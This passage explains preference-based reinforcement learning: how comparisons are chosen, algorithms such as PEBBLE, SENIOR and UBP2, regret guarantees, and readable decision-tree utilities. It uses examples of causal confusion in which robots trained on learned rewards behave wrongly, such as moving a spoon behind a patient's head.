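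In most of the experiments, utilities fitted to influenced answers produced near-optimal driving more often than those fitted to ordinary answers. The clearest exception was training people to judge by return in the same game. Their answers followed the return model much more closely, but utilities fitted to those answers under that model performed worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limits on what comparisons of return can identify. Even when people judge exactly as the algorithm assumes, their answers may not show whether finishing the delivery is worth more than driving around.

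## Choosing the comparisons and training the policy

If every pair shows the robot near the door, even many careful answers won't show how the teacher feels about the robot passing close to someone. An algorithm that collects comparisons during training therefore has to choose them well while the robot is still learning to get around.

### Two things to explore at once

A preference-based agent explores to learn where its actions lead, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but it also has to learn what the teacher wants. Wirth and colleagues describe these as two searches, one over policies and one over utilities, and each depends on the other. The teacher can't compare a wide arc with a dash until the robot has done both, and the robot has little reason to practise wide arcs until one of the teacher's answers suggests that distance matters.

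The two searches also differ in how much human time they need. The robot can usually make new crossings unattended, but a person has to judge every comparison. Wirth and colleagues complained in 2017 that many algorithms did not account for this difference. Some required a person to compare every possible pair, which for twenty crossings means 190 comparisons.

Most of the surveyed algorithms made the robot's actions partly random, on the assumption that the resulting variety would also produce informative pairs. Akrour and colleagues instead gave the robot a bonus for behaviour that would reduce uncertainty about the teacher, which required many extra trajectories before each question. Another algorithm lets the teacher correct a trajectory by hand, which supplies both a better trajectory and a preference.

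### Rules for choosing a pair

Suppose the algorithm has to learn two things about the teacher's preferences. The teacher may be cautious, valuing the arc at 5 and the dash at 2.8, or hurried, with these values swapped. The teacher may also value stopping in the doorway at −5 and bumping into the wall at −7.2, or the reverse. The algorithm initially assigns equal probability to all four combinations. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 2.2 in value means that the teacher picks the option they value more 90 per cent of the time.

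| Pair | Predicted chance of choosing the first | Disagreement | Information gain | Expected utility of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc or dash | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.53 bits | 4.8 |
| Two almost identical arcs | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.9 |
| Doorway or wall | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.53 bits | −5.2 |

The *disagreement* rule uses an ensemble, which is several networks fitted to the same answers from different starting points. The algorithm shows the teacher the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most. If half the networks fit a cautious teacher and half fit a hurried one, their predictions for the arc and the dash have a standard deviation of 0.4. A related rule uses a single prediction for each pair and picks the pair whose prediction is closest to 0.5, where entropy is highest. That rule can't distinguish between the three pairs in the table, because the average prediction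 is 0.5 for all of them.

A second approach maximises the *expected change in belief*. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the utility's weights $w$ and calculates how much the answer $I$ should reduce its entropy $H$, a measure of uncertainty:

$$H(w) - \mathbb{E}_I\left[H(w \mid I)\right].$$

If the teacher is initially equally likely to be cautious or hurried, their choice between the arc and the dash shifts the odds to nine to one, which removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty. Their choice between the doorway and the wall removes just as much, even though a good robot would do neither.

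*Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* (Akrour, 2024) objects to choosing questions by disagreement on these grounds. The aim is to find the best behaviour, which doesn't require a utility estimate equally accurate everywhere. The ideal rule would maximise the *expected posterior utility*, meaning the expected utility of the best available trajectory once the teacher has answered. Before any question, the robot can expect 3.9 from either the arc or the dash. After the teacher compares the two, it can expect 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2.8, or about 4.8. After the question about failures, it can still expect only 3.9.

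This takes a lot of computation, because the algorithm has to find the best trajectory again for every possible answer to every possible question. For some models of how teachers answer, the algorithm can find an equally good question much more easily by maximising the *expected utility of the option the teacher will choose*. In the table, this rule picks the arc and the dash. It favours pairs of good options that would suit different teachers.

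The rule for choosing comparisons also affects later explanations. An algorithm that compares only promising crossings collects little information about the others. If somebody asks why the robot ranks stopping in the doorway above touching the wall, the utility behind that ranking may be only a guess. Choosing comparisons for the information they provide would give a fuller account of the teacher's wishes, but the teacher would spend some time on answers that don't improve the robot.

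### What the rules cost

Measuring disagreement takes little computation, since the networks only have to make predictions for a batch of candidate pairs. Information gain requires a whole distribution over utilities and a separate calculation for each pair. *Posterior sampling* chooses a pair without scoring candidates. It draws two utilities at random from the current belief, trains a policy for each and shows the teacher one trajectory from each policy. This requires solving two reinforcement learning problems per question, or one if the algorithm reuses a policy from the previous round. Akrour notes that even one is hard to solve between questions when the policy is a deep network.

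*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared the rules that need less computation on a simulated four-legged robot. Choosing pairs by disagreement or entropy led to higher returns than choosing at random. Choosing pairs to cover the range of recorded behaviour did no better than random choice and took longer. The two successful rules also selected more pairs that the simulated teacher called equal, so a question can be useful even if the answer is "no difference".

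That may not hold for people. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SENIOR* that an uncertainty rule may select a clip in which the robot barely moves, which helps little and makes a wrong answer more likely. Akrour has a similar worry about a 2024 method that picks random pairs of clips from the robot's most recent behaviour. It outperformed earlier methods, but people may find such similar clips hard to rank.

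### Changing the environment to ask a better question

Sometimes no available comparison would reveal a teacher's priorities. If the room is so empty that the robot can keep its distance without losing time, a teacher who values caution and one who values speed will prefer the same path across it. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore redesigns the environment as well as the comparison.

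The method draws sets of weights from its current belief, keeps a few that differ strongly, and plans the best path for each. It calculates the information gain for every pair of these paths and keeps the pair with the highest gain. An outer search repeats this in altered environments, such as a street map with different surfaces on some roads, and the teacher sees the most informative pair overall.

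Twenty-five people used this method and two others, answering six questions per task. In one task a robot arm carried coffee across a cluttered table, and in the other a delivery robot chose a route through streets. Of the other two methods, one showed random paths in random environments, and the second planned for the average of the current belief and added some random exploration. The table gives median results, with workload and ease combined over both tasks.

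| Measure | CRED | Random paths | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the intended utility, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the intended utility, streets | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| "It was easy to choose" (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

The advantages were statistically significant, except the accuracy advantage over random paths in the table task. So the more informative questions were also easier to answer, which was not guaranteed. But Tung and colleagues told participants what to prefer, for instance to avoid asphalt, and compared the fitted utility with weights the researchers had set. The study tests whether six answers can convey an assigned goal, but not how well the method captures people's own preferences. The utility was also a weighted sum of a few known features. In simulation, accuracy on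 the street task levelled off after around 16 questions.

A person can follow the reason for each of these questions. For example, one path is best if asphalt matters most, and the other if distance does. A record of such questions should be easier to read than a list of pairs on which some networks disagreed, though nobody in the study tried to use it that way. Tung and colleagues name the computation required as a limitation, since the method searches over paths inside a search over environments.

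### Reusing experience when the utility changes

Each batch of answers changes the utility, which changes the reward for everything the robot has already done. The ten-second path that spends 4 seconds near the person had a utility of −4 when each of those seconds carried an extra penalty of 0.5. If new answers raise that penalty to 1, the same path has a utility of −6. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by using algorithms that learn only from fresh behaviour and then discard it, so their agents needed a lot of practice.

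PEBBLE, which Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel introduced in 2021, stores the robot's past steps and recalculates all their rewards whenever the utility changes, so training never mixes rewards from different versions of the utility. The robot also practises before the teacher answers the first question, earning a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Without this practice it would move at random, and the teacher would have little to compare in the clips.

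In the *B-Pref* tests, PEBBLE did better than an updated version of the 2017 method on most tasks, with the largest gains on robot-arm tasks. Lee and colleagues gave both methods the practice phase and the same rule for choosing pairs, so PEBBLE's advantage must have come from the rest of the training procedure, including the reuse of experience.

Relabelling makes past behaviour harder to explain. Someone who wants to know why the robot behaved as it did last week needs the utility learned by then, but relabelling has replaced the rewards computed from it. A designer who expects such questions has to save every version of the utility.

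### Simulated teachers and their mistakes

Testing algorithms on people is slow, so Lee and colleagues wrote a program to stand in for the teacher. It has access to the simulator's true reward $r$ and judges a clip $\sigma$ of $H$ steps by a weighted return:

$$R_\gamma(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t,a_t), \qquad \Pr(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R_\gamma(\sigma^1) - R_\gamma(\sigma^2))}}.$$

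A perfect teacher has $\gamma = 1$ and an infinite $\beta$, so it always picks the clip with the higher return. Each of the other five differs from it in one way.

| Teacher | Peculiarity |
|---|---|
| Random | $\beta = 1$, so close pairs often get the wrong answer |
| Mistaken | Reverses 10 per cent of answers |
| Short-sighted | $\gamma = 0.9$, so the end of the clip counts most |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips have very low returns |
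| Undecided | Answers "equal" if the returns are close |

In a 50-step clip, the short-sighted teacher gives the 40th step about a third as much weight as the last step, and gives the first step almost none.

The drop in performance described earlier for both PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method occurred with the random and mistaken teachers. Lee and colleagues tried label smoothing, which trains the network to treat every answer as slightly uncertain, but it didn't help. On the four-legged robot, the skipping and undecided teachers were more useful than the perfect one, which always picked a winner. That is a good reason to give people a "no difference" button.

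Real teachers presumably have several of these faults at once. They may also judge by more than the rewards inside the clip, which are all the simulated teachers use. The people in Knox and colleagues' delivery game, for example, also considered where a clip started and ended.

### SENIOR and UBP2

Two recent methods report large gains on Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Both used a perfect simulated teacher.

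SENIOR selects pairs of clips that should be easy to judge. It measures movement in each clip by how spread out the positions of the robot's hand are, and keeps the 30 per cent of pairs with the most movement. From these it chooses pairs in which the hand moves in clearly different directions in the two clips. A second component rewards the robot for visiting places that are common in the clips the teacher has compared but rare in the robot's own experience.

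Ni and colleagues gave each method between 250 and 1,000 comparisons, depending on the task. Averaged over six tasks, building SENIOR on a method called MRN raised success from 54 to 97 per cent, and building it on PEBBLE raised success from 53 to 86 per cent. SENIOR learned to lock a door almost perfectly from 250 comparisons, while the other methods needed at least 1,000. The method that limits comparisons to recent behaviour averaged 53 per cent, no better than PEBBLE alone.

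Ni and colleagues then ran the policies on a real robot arm, 20 times per task. SENIOR opened a door in 85 per cent of attempts and closed a box in 60 per cent, compared with 55 and 35 per cent for the best rivals. Its central idea is that people will find its pairs easier to compare, but the researchers did not have people compare any. When they made 10 per cent of the answers wrong, success dropped sharply, so a rule for choosing pairs that prevented mistakes would be valuable.

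Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, tackle the two searches together. Their agent learns a model of how the world responds to its actions, imagines possible futures and picks the plan with the highest score:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \left( \hat r_t + \lambda_r \sigma^r_t + \lambda_d \sigma^d_t \right) + \gamma^H \left( \hat q_H + \lambda_q \sigma^q_H \right).$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward and $\hat q_H$ is the predicted value of everything after the plan ends. The terms with $\sigma$ are bonuses for uncertainty about the reward, the world and the later value. For example, if a robot doesn't know whether it can squeeze past a table or whether the teacher would mind, both uncertainties add to the bonus for trying.

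On ten tasks, UBP2 averaged 76.1 per cent success during training. Without the bonuses or its rule for choosing pairs, it averaged 62.6 per cent, and two older methods averaged 60.8 and 61.6 per cent. UBP2 still did poorly on the hardest tasks, averaging 29.9 per cent on one that involved a hammer.

Nabail and colleagues also removed UBP2's components one at a time. Without the bonus for uncertainty about the world, the average fell to 69.8. Without the bonus for uncertainty about the reward, it hardly changed, at 75.5. In these tasks, learning how the world works seems to have been harder than learning the reward. The average fell to 69.3 without UBP2's rule for choosing questions, which favours pairs that combine a high predicted reward with uncertainty. No such rule has proved best everywhere. Choosing by entropy gave a success rate of 0.1 per cent on opening a door, although it had been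 one of the best rules for the four-legged robot in *B-Pref*.

### Learning from recorded behaviour

Offline methods start from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and a teacher's answers about some pairs of segments. The usual procedure fits a utility to the answers, uses it to assign a reward to every recorded step, and trains a policy on the result. The robot doesn't practise, so it can't hurt anyone while it learns. Some offline methods still select which pairs the teacher compares, but only from the recordings.

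Yang and colleagues' method learns from unlabelled recordings before it uses any preferences. They normally gave it 2,000 comparisons, and cutting these to 200 lowered its performance on the four-legged robot by only about 10 per cent. With up to 20 per cent of the answers reversed, its performance declined gradually and stayed above that of the other methods. Results with human labels were less consistent. On one set of recordings of a robotic hand turning a pen, the method scored 70 and an older direct method scored 76, but on another set it scored 89 and the older method scored 75.

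Answers cannot make up for missing recordings. In a task where a point has to reach one of four corners, the method's average score was 927 for the top left corner and 6 for the bottom right. Yang and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the recordings, in which the point rarely visited the bottom right.

*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why offline methods need so many answers. These methods explore the recordings inefficiently when choosing questions, and they over-optimise the fitted utility. Over-optimisation is harder to correct offline because the robot never tries the behaviour that the utility overrates.

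### How many comparisons it takes

The numbers vary by a factor of several hundred thousand.

| Task | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Toy problems in the survey by Wirth and colleagues | 5 to 40 |
| CRED, with a few known features | 6 |
| SENIOR, simulated robot arm | 250 to 1,000 |
| Christiano and colleagues, simulated robots | 700 |
| Yang and colleagues, recorded behaviour | 200 to 2,000 |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari games | 5,500 |
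| Chess agent in the survey by Wirth and colleagues | 2.12 million |

The chess agent learned from a fixed collection of preferences between positions, which its designers derived from annotated games instead of asking anyone millions of questions. Most of the remaining variation comes from how much the designer supplies in advance. A handful of answers can set the weights of a few known features, while a deep network has to learn from the answers which features matter.

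Deep methods typically need 500 or more answers, which Akrour considers unrealistic. He wants to use preferences to advise individual farmers on watering and fertilising their crops, and one farmer won't answer 500 questions. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, a task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time, and several contractors shared the work. Sharing the work defeats the purpose if the policy is meant to suit one person. At three to five seconds per answer, the 250 comparisons that SENIOR used on its easier tasks would take 13 to 21 minutes, which one person could manage.

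### What the guarantees promise

Theorists measure how much an agent loses while it learns. They call the total *regret*, which is a different quantity from the regret of a single clip. If $V(\pi)$ is the expected utility of a policy, $\pi^*$ is the best policy, and the agent runs policies $\pi_{i1}$ and $\pi_{i2}$ to produce the $i$-th comparison, then after $N$ comparisons

$$\text{Regret}(N) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ 2V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_{i1}) - V(\pi_{i2}) \right].$$

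If the best policy is worth 10 and the two being compared are worth 7 and 9, the comparison adds 3 + 1 = 4 to the regret. Under the usual guarantee, regret grows more slowly than the number of comparisons, $N$, so the average regret per comparison shrinks towards zero. If regret grew like $\sqrt{N}$, a hundred times as many comparisons would cut that average to a tenth.

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they believed was the first such guarantee. Their algorithm applies posterior sampling to both searches. It draws two guesses, each consisting of a model of the world and a utility, works out the best policy for each, runs both policies and obtains a preference between the two resulting trajectories.

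The proof requires a finite number of states and actions, and a utility that adds up over steps. It also assumes that the probability of preferring a trajectory rises linearly with the difference in utility, which is simpler than the Bradley–Terry curve. The result is an average over the algorithm's prior distribution and holds only in the long run, so it doesn't guarantee how well the robot will do after 50 answers.

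Later work went beyond small, finite problems. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) credits Runzhe Wu and Wen Sun with developing, in 2023, the first computationally practical algorithm with a near-optimal regret bound for problems where the environment's dynamics and the rewards are linear in known features.

Chen and colleagues prove a different kind of guarantee, which bounds the number of comparisons needed to find a good policy. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, then with high probability their algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after roughly

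$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\; d\; H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons, leaving out constants and logarithms. $H$ is the number of steps in a trajectory, and $d$ reflects how many different utilities and values the algorithm has to consider. $C_{\text{cov}}$ is smaller when a single spread of experience covers everywhere that the candidate policies might go. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number, and doubling the length of a trajectory multiplies it by eight.

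With 50 steps and an error of 0.1, $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ alone is 12.5 million. Practical systems need far fewer comparisons because the bound covers the worst case, so it is more useful for showing what makes a problem hard than for deciding how many comparisons to collect. The bound assumes that teachers follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the functions the algorithm considers include close approximations to the true utility and the true long-term values. These functions must also be rich enough to represent every intermediate calculation. In general, the algorithm would be very slow to run.

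Chen and colleagues show that an agent that sees only a total score can get stuck gathering no useful data, however long it continues, if it fits the reward first and then explores on the basis of that fit. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting rewards and long-term values together. Most practical systems that learn from comparisons fit the utility separately, so the result is relevant to them.

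Nabail and colleagues prove that the regret of an idealised UBP2 grows more slowly than the number of episodes if the world and the utility are smooth, the uncertainty estimates are accurate, the planner always finds the best plan, and errors in the predicted long-term values don't build up too fast. They acknowledge that the ensembles they used in practice may not meet the condition on uncertainty, and that the proof could treat learning from preferences more explicitly.

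All these guarantees concern the agent's behaviour. An agent can have low regret even if its fitted utility is wrong about everything it has learned to avoid, so the guarantees don't mean that the utility reliably describes the teacher's reasons.

### Recognising bad feedback

A practitioner has no true reward to check against, but can look for other signs of trouble.

If there are too few comparisons, the fitted utility predicts the answers it was trained on much better than answers held back for testing, and the networks in an ensemble still assign different utilities to the robot's current behaviour. A more direct test is to retrain on half the answers. If the robot then performs much worse, more answers would probably help.

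One sign of badly chosen comparisons is that new answers stop changing anything. In the simulations by Tung and colleagues, the method that planned for the average belief ran out of informative questions after about eight, and its accuracy levelled off near 60 per cent. A person watching the clips will also quickly notice if the robot hardly moves or if the clips all come from the same corner of the room. A large share of "equal" answers is a weaker sign, because the best rules in *B-Pref* produced more of them.

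To find inconsistent comparisons, the practitioner can repeat some questions later with the two clips swapped. If a teacher contradicts 20 per cent of the earlier answers, and the errors are independent, about 11 per cent of all answers are wrong, slightly more than the share that badly hurt SENIOR's performance. Repeating questions won't reveal a teacher who is consistent but judges in a way the preference model excludes. With such a teacher, the utility keeps failing to predict new answers, however many the algorithm collects. In that case the practitioner should question the preference model before blaming the teacher.

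## Making the learned utility readable

A practitioner who suspects that a fitted utility is wrong may want to read it, which is easy if it is a weighted sum of two features. But most current systems use neural networks with tens of thousands of weights or more, and fitting those weights to comparisons does not make them easier to read. To make the utility readable, the designer has to restrict its form, build it from features that people understand, or simplify it before showing it to anyone.

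### Turning comparisons into a tree

Bewley and Lecue restrict the utility to a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that each compare one measurement with a threshold. For the robot in the room, the first test might be whether the person is at least a metre away. The tests divide all possible states and actions into regions, and every step in a region earns the same reward. A reader can work out the utility of a crossing by multiplying the number of steps in each region by that region's reward and adding the results.

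Finding the best tree for a set of comparisons would take too much computation, so the algorithm works in stages, first giving each trajectory a score. The teacher's label $y$ is the estimated probability that one trajectory is better than the other, limited to between 0.1 and 0.9 to allow for mistakes. Bewley and Lecue use Thurstone's preference model, which resembles the Bradley–Terry model but uses the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$ instead of the logistic curve. In its simplest version, the difference between the two scores is $\Phi^{-1}(y)$. For example, if the teacher strongly prefers an arc to a dash and the label is 0.9, the difference is 1.28, and the scores, centred on zero, are +0.64 for the arc and −0.64 for the dash. With more comparisons, the algorithm picks the scores that best match all the differences.

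Next it shares the scores among regions. Suppose each trajectory has 10 steps. The arc spends 8 of them at least a metre from the person and 2 closer, while the dash spends 2 far away and 8 close. If $N_{xi}$ is the number of steps that trajectory $i$ spends in region $x$, $T$ is the length of a trajectory and $\mu_i$ is its score, the reward for the region is

$$r_x = \frac{\sum_i \frac{N_{xi}}{T}\,\mu_i}{\sum_i N_{xi}}, \qquad r_{\text{far}} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.64 + 0.2 \times (-0.64)}{8 + 2} \approx 0.038.$$

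The same calculation gives −0.038 for the region near the person. In effect, it divides each trajectory's score equally among its steps, so each step here gets 0.064 or −0.064. A region's reward is the average of these values over the steps in it.

The algorithm also sets the boundaries between regions. Before any split, the single region has an average of zero, and the squared differences between the steps' shares and that average add up to 0.082. Splitting at one metre reduces the total to 0.053. The algorithm tries splitting on every measurement at every threshold that occurs in the compared trajectories, makes the split that reduces the total most, and repeats this until the tree has 100 regions.

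A tree that large is hard to read and probably fits noise in the data. The algorithm therefore undoes the splits one at a time, most recent first, and checks how well each smaller tree predicts the labels. It adds a penalty of 0.01 per region to the prediction error and keeps the tree with the lowest total.

Sharing credit equally among steps is crude. In the example, the finished tree gives the arc a utility of 0.23 instead of 0.64, although it still ranks the arc above the dash. Rewards of ±0.107 would reproduce the scores exactly. Bewley and Lecue tried fitting the rewards that way, but this gave extreme values to regions visited only by very good or very bad trajectories, sometimes because of a single step. Equal sharing was more stable, and anyone can check the result by counting steps.

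### Four tasks and about an hour of answers

Bewley and Lecue tested the algorithm on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, crossing a maze to reach food while avoiding lava, and driving a car to a goal past four obstacles. Each tree was learned from 600 to 620 labels, which they estimate would take a person about an hour to provide. In the first two experiments, the trajectories came from agents that had trained on each task's hand-written reward. A simulated teacher judged the trajectories by that reward, and then 62 people judged them by eye, each making ten comparisons per task. New agents then trained on the resulting trees.

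| Task | Labels from the simulated teacher | Labels from 62 people |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | As good as the original agent | Slightly below the simulated teacher's result |
| Spacecraft | Slightly below the original agent | Slightly below the simulated teacher's result |
| Maze | Slightly below the original agent | Failed |
| Car | As good as the original agent | Failed |

The participants also ranked the tasks by how hard they were to judge, and this ranking predicted which tasks would succeed. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the algorithm used the growing tree to choose pairs for the simulated teacher but gave people random pairs.

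In the maze, a high-reward region covered the whole upper third, so the agents solved most of the maze but had no incentive to continue to the food. Most recorded trajectories that reached the upper third went on to the food, so sharing credit equally across steps gave the earlier steps as much credit as the last ones.

### What the tree revealed about the car

The maze is an example of *causal confusion*, in which a learner mistakes something that merely accompanies success for its cause. In the driving task, more strangely, some cars trained on people's answers reached the goal while others made no attempt to.

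Bewley and Lecue found the reason by reading the tree. Its first two tests sensibly gave the highest reward for being within 1.16 units of the goal and a smaller one for being within 5.84. Farther away, the tree penalised the car for leaving a corridor about 3.3 units wide along its starting direction. Inside the corridor, it rewarded the car for facing away from the goal.

Both rules came from the recordings. The car always started facing right, so goals to the right were easier to reach, and most successful cars drove straight ahead and stayed in the corridor. Many also turned away from the goal at first to get around an obstacle. Many unsuccessful cars drove directly at the goal and spent a long time stuck against an obstacle. A car far from the goal and facing it was therefore more likely to be in a losing trajectory than a winning one.

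The tree showed which rewards were wrong, but the researchers needed to know about the starting positions, obstacles and recordings to work out why. The thresholds for facing away were almost the same on the left and right, at 2.15 and 2.18 radians, so the rule was unlikely to be an accident. A better tree would have penalised touching an obstacle. The algorithm had a measurement for this, but the researchers suspect that people had not penalised collisions consistently enough for it to be useful.

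The tree also made it possible to compare individual episodes. Episodes 950 and 975 of one training run both ranked in the top tenth by learned utility, so their totals alone would have suggested two similar successes. The regions they visited show that the car reached the goal in episode 950 but drove straight ahead with the goal behind it in episode 975.

### Fixing the utility too early

Causal confusion is less likely to last if the teacher keeps answering preference queries while the agent trains, because the teacher can reject the first cars that drive past the goal. The designer then has to decide when to stop asking and freeze the utility. Bewley and Lecue tried querying during training in the maze and spacecraft tasks, with one human teacher, who was also an author.

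In the first runs, they fixed the tree after 100 episodes. The agents quickly reached a high utility, but their performance on the task's original reward then gradually fell. In the maze, the region with the highest reward extended beyond the food, so the agent sometimes stopped just short of it. For the spacecraft, the tree rewarded being near the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed. The teacher had not had enough opportunity to correct these faults in the first 100 episodes.

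For the second runs, the researchers spread the same number of labels over 300 of the 400 episodes in the maze and 190 of the 200 for the spacecraft. The highest reward in the maze now covered only the food. The spacecraft's tree rewarded a slow descent and penalised speeds above 0.55. Both agents almost matched the ones trained on the hand-written reward. Each condition had only one run, so these results are suggestive at best. The teacher had also seen the first runs fail, which may have improved the later answers.

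Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, found that extending the existing tree after each batch of answers tended to preserve poor early splits, so their version of the algorithm grows a new tree from scratch at every update. The rules still tend to stabilise as answers accumulate, so someone following the training does not have to read a completely different tree each time.

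### The price compared with a neural network

The same paper compares trees with neural networks on three simulated aircraft tasks. The 2023 paper on fast-jet flights by Bewley and colleagues reports the same experiment but focuses more on its use in aviation. A simulated teacher made 1,000 comparisons among 200 flights for each utility. The table shows the median performance loss over ten runs when agents trained on the fitted utility instead of the true reward. Random behaviour counts as a loss of 100 per cent.

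| Task | Neural network | Tree, new splitting rule | Tree, original splitting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow an aircraft on a straight path | 0% | 12.0% | 28.4% |
| Chase an aircraft that turns unpredictably | −3.0% | 4.0% | 12.6% |
| Approach a runway | 1.4% | 5.0% | 6.2% |

A negative loss means that agents did better than with the true reward, perhaps because the fitted utility gave more guidance along the way. The new rule chooses the split that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted comparisons. With this rule, the loss was about 4 to 12 percentage points higher for a readable utility than for a neural network. The gap was smallest on the task with the most complicated reward, but three tasks are too few to establish a trend. For both trees and networks, performance dropped significantly only when more than around 20 per cent of the teacher's answers were wrong.

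The trees had about 20 regions each. For the chase task, the researchers examined the most successful of the ten trees, which had 17. The true reward contained a large penalty for flying below an altitude of 50, and the tree had learned exactly that threshold. Agents trained on this tree flew below 50 in only 8 of 500 flights. The true reward also favoured a distance of 20 from the other aircraft, but the tree did not capture this, since its lowest distance threshold was 43.3.

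Bewley and colleagues could trace the low reward for flying too low back to the teacher's comparisons. Only four of the 200 flights had entered that region, for a total of 30 steps. In all 49 comparisons between one of these flights and one that had visited the neighbouring region above the limit, the teacher had preferred the latter. Tracing can also expose weak evidence. One region with a high reward contained a single step, in which the aircraft was very far from its target. The reward was high only because the rest of that flight had gone well.

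The researchers also used the tree to write a commentary on one of the rule-breaking flights. It describes the reward rising over the first 16 steps as the aircraft closes in, then dropping sharply when the aircraft falls below the altitude limit. The researchers suggest that trainee pilots could learn from such commentaries, although no pilots took part in the study.

Much of this readability depends on the 30 measurements available to the tree, which the researchers chose with help from aerospace engineers. Almost anyone can understand "altitude below 50", but the angle between the upward axes of two aircraft will mean more to a pilot than to a layperson.

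### Trees that read images

If the input is an image, there may be no measurements to put in the tests. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, let the tree learn its tests from raw inputs. In the simplest version, each test takes a weighted sum of all the inputs $\mathbf{x}$ and converts it into a probability of going left:

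$$p(\mathbf{x}) = \operatorname{logistic}\big(\beta(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b)\big).$$

These probabilities change smoothly with the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$, so the whole tree can learn from comparisons as a neural network does. The reward can be either soft or hard. A soft reward is the average of the values at all the tree's end points, weighted by the chance of reaching each, while a hard reward is the value at the end of the most likely path. Only a hard reward comes from a short series of decisions that a reader can follow.

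Kalra and Brown began with balancing a pole on a cart, a problem with two inputs. The simulated teacher's preferences were based on keeping the pole nearly upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre of the track. In the training data, the pole usually fell long before the cart got that far, so the comparisons contained little evidence about the limit on the cart's position. A tree with three tests relied mostly on the pole's angle and had no clear boundary for the cart's position.

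Agents trained on this tree's hard reward got a perfect score of 200 from the usual starting position. When they started at the edge of the permitted track, they averaged 7.7, compared with 172 for agents trained on the true reward. Kalra and Brown call this *silent misalignment*, because the utility is wrong but the agent performs well until conditions change. A neural utility had the same fault, and agents trained on it averaged 20.7 from the edge. Kalra and Brown found the neural utility's fault only by training those agents, whereas a reader could see the tree's fault before training.

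The next experiment used small images of handwritten digits, where the digit determined the reward. With digits from 0 to 3, a tree with three tests reached 95 per cent of the best possible return using hard rewards and 98 per cent using soft ones, while a neural network reached 99.5 per cent. Pictures of the pixels that influenced each test made it fairly clear which digits the test separated. With all ten digits, the returns were similar. However, the tree needed four levels of tests, and Kalra and Brown found it hard to interpret.

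On two Atari games, the trees did worse than a neural network. The figures below are averages of the middle half of the runs.

| Game | Best tree with soft rewards | Best tree with hard rewards | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 29.3 | 16.6 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider | 94.9 | 64.1 | 254.9 |

The more readable version of the tree performed worse, and it was still hard to read because each input contained 28,224 pixel values. For each test in the tree, Kalra and Brown compared the screens most likely to go left with those least likely to, and guessed what distinguished them.

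This was still enough to find some faults. In Breakout, the tree rewarded screens with missing bricks instead of the moment when the ball hit a brick. In Beam Rider, it gave no reward for a yellow flash, which appears when the player destroys an enemy ship or loses a life. Agents trained on the tree stayed at one side of the screen and never fired. Agents trained on the neural utility did the same, but in that case the researchers had no warning.

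### Accurate predictions and bad policies

Testing a fitted utility on held-back answers often misses causal confusion, because those answers concern much the same behaviour as the training answers. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted neural utilities to 52,326 comparisons from a simulated teacher in each of three robot-arm tasks, then trained agents on those utilities.

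| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success with the fitted utility | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, almost every recorded movement took place in front of the patient's face. The learned utility therefore favoured a lower value of the spoon's position minus the mouth's position, when it should have favoured a smaller distance between them. A lower value means a smaller distance only while the spoon is in front of the mouth. Past the mouth, the value becomes negative, so the utility gave a higher reward for moving the spoon behind the patient's head than for feeding the patient.

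The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. The utility correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the test data, which contained nothing like the fast spin. Tien and colleagues examined the network with a *saliency map*, which shows how much the predicted reward changes when each input changes slightly. The map showed that the reward rose with the speed of one joint, which helps explain the spinning.

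A map like this makes part of a neural utility readable, but it shows only local effects, so the reader must work out how they combine. The map is also easier to interpret once the robot is spinning. The true reward did not use joint angles or speeds, and removing them from the utility's inputs greatly improved the robot's behaviour. A short list of relevant inputs can therefore make a utility more accurate as well as easier to read.

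*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with current methods. A simulated teacher preferred trajectories in which a robot handled the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube was always the same colour during training. When the researchers swapped the colours, the accuracy of utilities trained on images fell from 83 to 17 per cent for picking up a cube and from 100 to 5 per cent for pulling one, so the second utility chose the wrong cube almost every time.

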